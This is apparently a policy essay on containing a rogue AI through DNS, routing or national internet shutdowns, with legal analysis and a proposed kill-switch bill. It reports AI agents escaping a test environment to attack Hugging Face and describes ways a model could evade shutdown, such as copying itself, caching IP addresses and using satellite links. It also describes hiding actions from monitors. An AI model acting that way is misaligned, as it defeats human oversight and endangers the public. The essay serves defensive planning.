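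A rogue AI could withstand a shutdown of the domain name system by keeping its own list of IP addresses. The shutdown itself would also be difficult. The system's 13 root servers direct resolvers to the registries for endings such as .com. Twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Each root server has many copies, nearly 2,000 in all, and the operators would have to shut down every one. Resolvers also store earlier answers, so Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day.

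Workers could also disconnect cables and equipment. There are more than 1,000 internet exchanges, where networks hand traffic to each other, and hundreds of submarine cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. A complete disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and he considers it infeasible because satellites and private links between companies would still work.

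A 500-gigabyte model would take more than four days to cross a 10-megabit-per-second satellite link, but copies of the model could still exchange commands over it. Copies inside the same data centre could communicate at full speed.

Vermeer expects massive economic harm and disruption to financial systems, public safety, traffic control, military operations and the control systems of critical infrastructure, but he doesn't estimate the cost. None of the three methods would delete the rogue AI, so people would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise that work without the internet.

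He concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work, so governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with partners before a crisis. His analysis is preliminary, and it contains less about what several countries could achieve together with a plan agreed beforehand.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also studied how officials might react to such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

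The exercise began with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through systems worldwide, and had begun taking over factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

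During the first half, participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

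A real government might have to wait more than a week for an answer. Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had attacked it until 11 days after the attack began.

Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was attacking. They chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. All four groups also wanted to shut down selected systems, but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems to shut down first, so they resorted to the government's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which covers much of the economy.

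Smith and colleagues recorded what participants wanted but not whether it would have worked. Vermeer is one of the report's four authors, so its findings aren't independent support for his conclusions.

### National shutdowns in Egypt and Iran

Governments can take a country offline within an hour. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, 2011) reports that Egypt's government ordered internet providers to shut down in January 2011, two days after mass protests began. About 2,500 of Egypt's 2,928 visible address blocks disappeared from global routing tables within 20 minutes, according to Lantern, a maker of software for getting around censorship, which summarises measurements that Dainotti and his colleagues later published. *Connectivity status for Egypt* (Labovitz, 2011), a message sent to other network engineers that night, reported that traffic had fallen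 to "a handful of megabits".

Lantern notes that the stock exchange and two national banks stayed connected for four more days. Providers began restoring routes on 2 February, and most were back within half an hour.

Associated Press' *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011) reports an estimated loss of $90 million, or $18 million a day. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, based this on the blocked services' share of the economy, about 3% to 4%. The estimate therefore leaves out much of the harm to those services' users. Brookings (2016), a think tank, notes that hospitals and factories lost access to online information.

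Applied to an American economy of roughly $30 trillion a year, the same method gives:

$30 trillion ÷ 365 × 3% to 4% = about $2.5 billion to $3.3 billion a day

The real cost would probably be much higher, because American businesses now depend on the internet far more than Egyptian ones did in 2011.

Iran cut itself off from the global internet twice in 2026. The first shutdown began on 8 January, during nationwide protests. According to the Internet Society, traffic started falling at around 16:00 UTC and was near zero by 16:45. Iran's domestic network, which the authorities had kept running during a shutdown in 2025, also went down, and landline calls worked only intermittently. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, by the outage-measurement project IODA, cites a report that the operation appeared rushed. But Filterwatch (2026), an Iranian digital rights group, considers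 it calculated, because most of Iran's newer IPv6 addresses had disappeared from routing tables hours before traffic fell.

The second shutdown began on 28 February, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Cloudflare (2026) recorded traffic at well under 1% of its earlier level until a partial restoration 87 days later, on 26 May. Most of Iran's IPv4 addresses stayed in global routing tables, so the authorities probably filtered traffic and let approved users through instead of withdrawing routes, as Egypt had.

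Authorities led by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of the armed forces, imposed this second shutdown over the objections of civilian officials, according to the Daily Herald's *Iran internet blackout tightens military’s grip on civilian life*. The domestic network still provided local websites, state media and some banking and healthcare. DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026) reports that President Masoud Pezeshkian eventually ordered internet access restored.

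An official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day and indirect damage at $70 million to $80 million a day, according to RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians*. If the second figure already includes the direct losses, as other coverage suggests, the 87-day shutdown cost up to $7 billion. Some businesses could buy access, but this was of little use to online shops whose customers were still offline.

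Both governments wanted to stop people from communicating, not to stop software, so they protected banks and other important organisations from the shutdowns. Their methods would have worked poorly against a rogue AI because those organisations have the kind of servers that a capable agent would need. An agent already inside an Iranian data centre could have lost its foreign connections in March and still reached hospitals and banks over the domestic network.

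These shutdowns would also be difficult to copy in the United States. Egypt's submarine cables all connected to the rest of the country through one building, which the state telecoms company controlled. Lantern's summary attributes the ease of the shutdown to the small number of state-controlled companies involved. American traffic, by contrast, leaves the country over many privately owned routes.

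### The president's powers under section 706

American carriers would normally need a legal order before cutting off large numbers of customers who had done nothing wrong. The president might be able to issue one under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. Its text in the U.S. Code, *War powers of President*, allows the president to give defence communications priority on carriers' networks during a war. Other parts of the section allow the president to close any "station for radio communications" and any "facility or station for wire communications". Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat to shut down the internet?* interprets these terms to include mobile networks and the internet.

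The president can close radio networks after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency, but can close wired networks only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. A president could therefore close mobile networks because a rogue AI was endangering the public, but would have to describe the danger as a threat of war to close the fibre networks that carry most data. This would be easier if a foreign state had sent the agents. RAND's participants disagreed about who was attacking, and the answer could also determine what the president may legally do.

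JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) argues that the law doesn't define "war" or "national emergency" in a way that would restrain a president, and that Congress has no oversight. The second claim is slightly overstated, because for wired networks the law lets Congress end the measures early by resolution, although a 1983 Supreme Court ruling on similar arrangements makes it doubtful that the president would have to obey.

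Courts have given little guidance. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania notes that most of the relevant rulings are over a century old, concern telegraphs and telephones, and defer heavily to the president. According to *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, a Senate committee wrote in 2010 that the president could use the section to shut down a network. No president appears to have tried this with the internet.

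In 2020, two members of Congress proposed limits on the president's power over communications networks, but the bill didn't become law. The Office of Rep. Eshoo's *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act* would have let the president act only against an imminent and specific threat to life or national security, using the least restrictive method and notifying congressional leaders within 12 hours. According to Next TV's *Bill Would Check POTUS Power Over Networks*, the sponsors accepted that nobody could shut down the internet as a whole, but worried that a president could block Americans' access to it.

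Even on the broadest reading, section 706 gives the president no control over carriers abroad, which Vermeer's routing option would require.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Switching off a model does far less damage than switching off a network. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a model to be switched off. The Secretary would act through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

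Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the intrusion in support of the bill, but the draft is dated 13 July, so they had started work on it before OpenAI's disclosure.

The bill covers a company that meets all three of these conditions:

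- It operates an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million, or a product that includes such a system.
- It offers the AI to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the AI in the previous calendar year.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, suspend particular accounts, end all access and shut the model down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, including throttling. In the bill, throttling means slowing the model, limiting users' access to it or reducing its computing power, not slowing internet traffic.

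An emergency order could follow once the secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Unintended behaviour by the AI would count if it killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage. Interfering with a shutdown, hiding actions from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal that nobody intended would count regardless of how much harm it caused.

The company would have to comply as soon as practicable and preserve the model's weights and records. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order. Fines for disobeying could reach $20 million a day.

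These powers wouldn't apply to access providers or backbone carriers that only transport data, because these companies don't operate an AI model. A cloud company that only rents out servers doesn't appear to qualify either, but if it also sells access to a large model and earns enough from it, the bill would cover that part of its business. The bill's coverage could change, because the secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. But the abilities the bill requires all concern a company's own AI, and none involves blocking traffic or disconnecting a customer's server.

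The bill may not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens within "structured testing", and the agents were taking a test when they got out of their closed environment. The secretary could argue that the test ended once they left. Most of the agents also ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't offer to the public. OpenAI would probably be a covered company because of its other products, but the bill could state more plainly that internal models count too.

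The bill would do little about an open-weight model on hijacked hardware, because the company that published the model can't switch off other people's copies. Semafor adds that a capable model might resist a shutdown, for instance by copying itself elsewhere. Businesses that depend on a model could also lose it without warning. The bill partly addresses this by having the secretary consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure.

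PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed the bill as still in committee in August, and it has not become law.

### Preparing to disconnect part of the network

Vermeer recommends that governments and companies coordinate before a crisis so that they can respond locally, regionally or nationally. Participants in RAND's exercise similarly wanted a detailed plan for shutting down selected systems.

| What is cut off | What an agent could still do | Who else would lose service |
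|---|---|---|
| One hosted model | Continue if it has access to another model | Everyone who uses that model |
| One data centre's outside connections | Run and spread inside the building | Customers whose systems are there |
| A country's foreign connections | Attack domestic targets, perhaps use satellites | Anyone who relies on services abroad |
| The domain name system | Connect by IP address | Most people, after about a day |
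| Backbone routing | Use local networks and private links | Nearly everyone, including the people responding |

The first two rows provide the best case for preparation. Most servers that can run the largest models are in data centres, so isolating the affected data centres could cut many capable agents off from their targets while leaving households online. It would still do harm, because data centres also host hospital records, messaging apps and ambulance dispatch systems.

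The cost of a mistake is another reason to start small. Suppose an agent would do $5 billion of damage, and officials could prevent it either by isolating one data centre, costing $50 million, or by a one-day national shutdown, costing $3 billion. Isolating the data centre is justified if the chance that the threat is real exceeds 1% ($50 million ÷ $5 billion), but the national shutdown is justified only if that chance exceeds 60% ($3 billion ÷ $5 billion). Officials would rarely be that sure in the first hours. In June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the right agents and still misjudged it.

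Rehearsals could reveal dependencies that nobody has written down. A hospital might keep its records in one cloud and its login system in another, and discover only in a drill that it needs both. Staff would also find out whether they could reach each other with the network down. Participants in one of RAND's runs asked, for this reason, for a separate, trusted way to communicate.

A shutdown could block emergency calls, since many phone companies now carry calls over the same networks as other data. To keep calls working in a wider shutdown, operators could leave each line a little bandwidth. At 100 kilobits per second, a line can carry a voice call, but copying a 500-gigabyte AI model would take more than a year.

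The most serious objection is that governments could abuse the power to shut down networks. Egypt's government used its shutdown against protesters. Iran's did the same in January, and its security services kept the shutdown going while civilian officials argued against it. A government could just as easily use a well-rehearsed national shutdown to silence its opponents. A plan limited to particular data centres and hosted models would be less useful for that purpose, though a government could still misuse it against a messaging service. The tests in the 2020 bill would be a sensible starting point for any such power, together with automatic expiry after a few days unless a court agrees to an extension.

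These risks seem acceptable for isolating data centres and switching off hosted models, if the rules are public and the exercises include hospitals and emergency services. A national shutdown would do far more damage and might leave the agent running, so preparing one is much harder to justify.

Reconnecting may be the hardest part to plan. A single surviving copy of the agent could start spreading again once the connection returns, so investigators would have to check every isolated machine while hospitals and businesses pressed to get their systems back. Companies and governments therefore need to agree beforehand on who checks the machines and how much evidence is enough to reconnect them.
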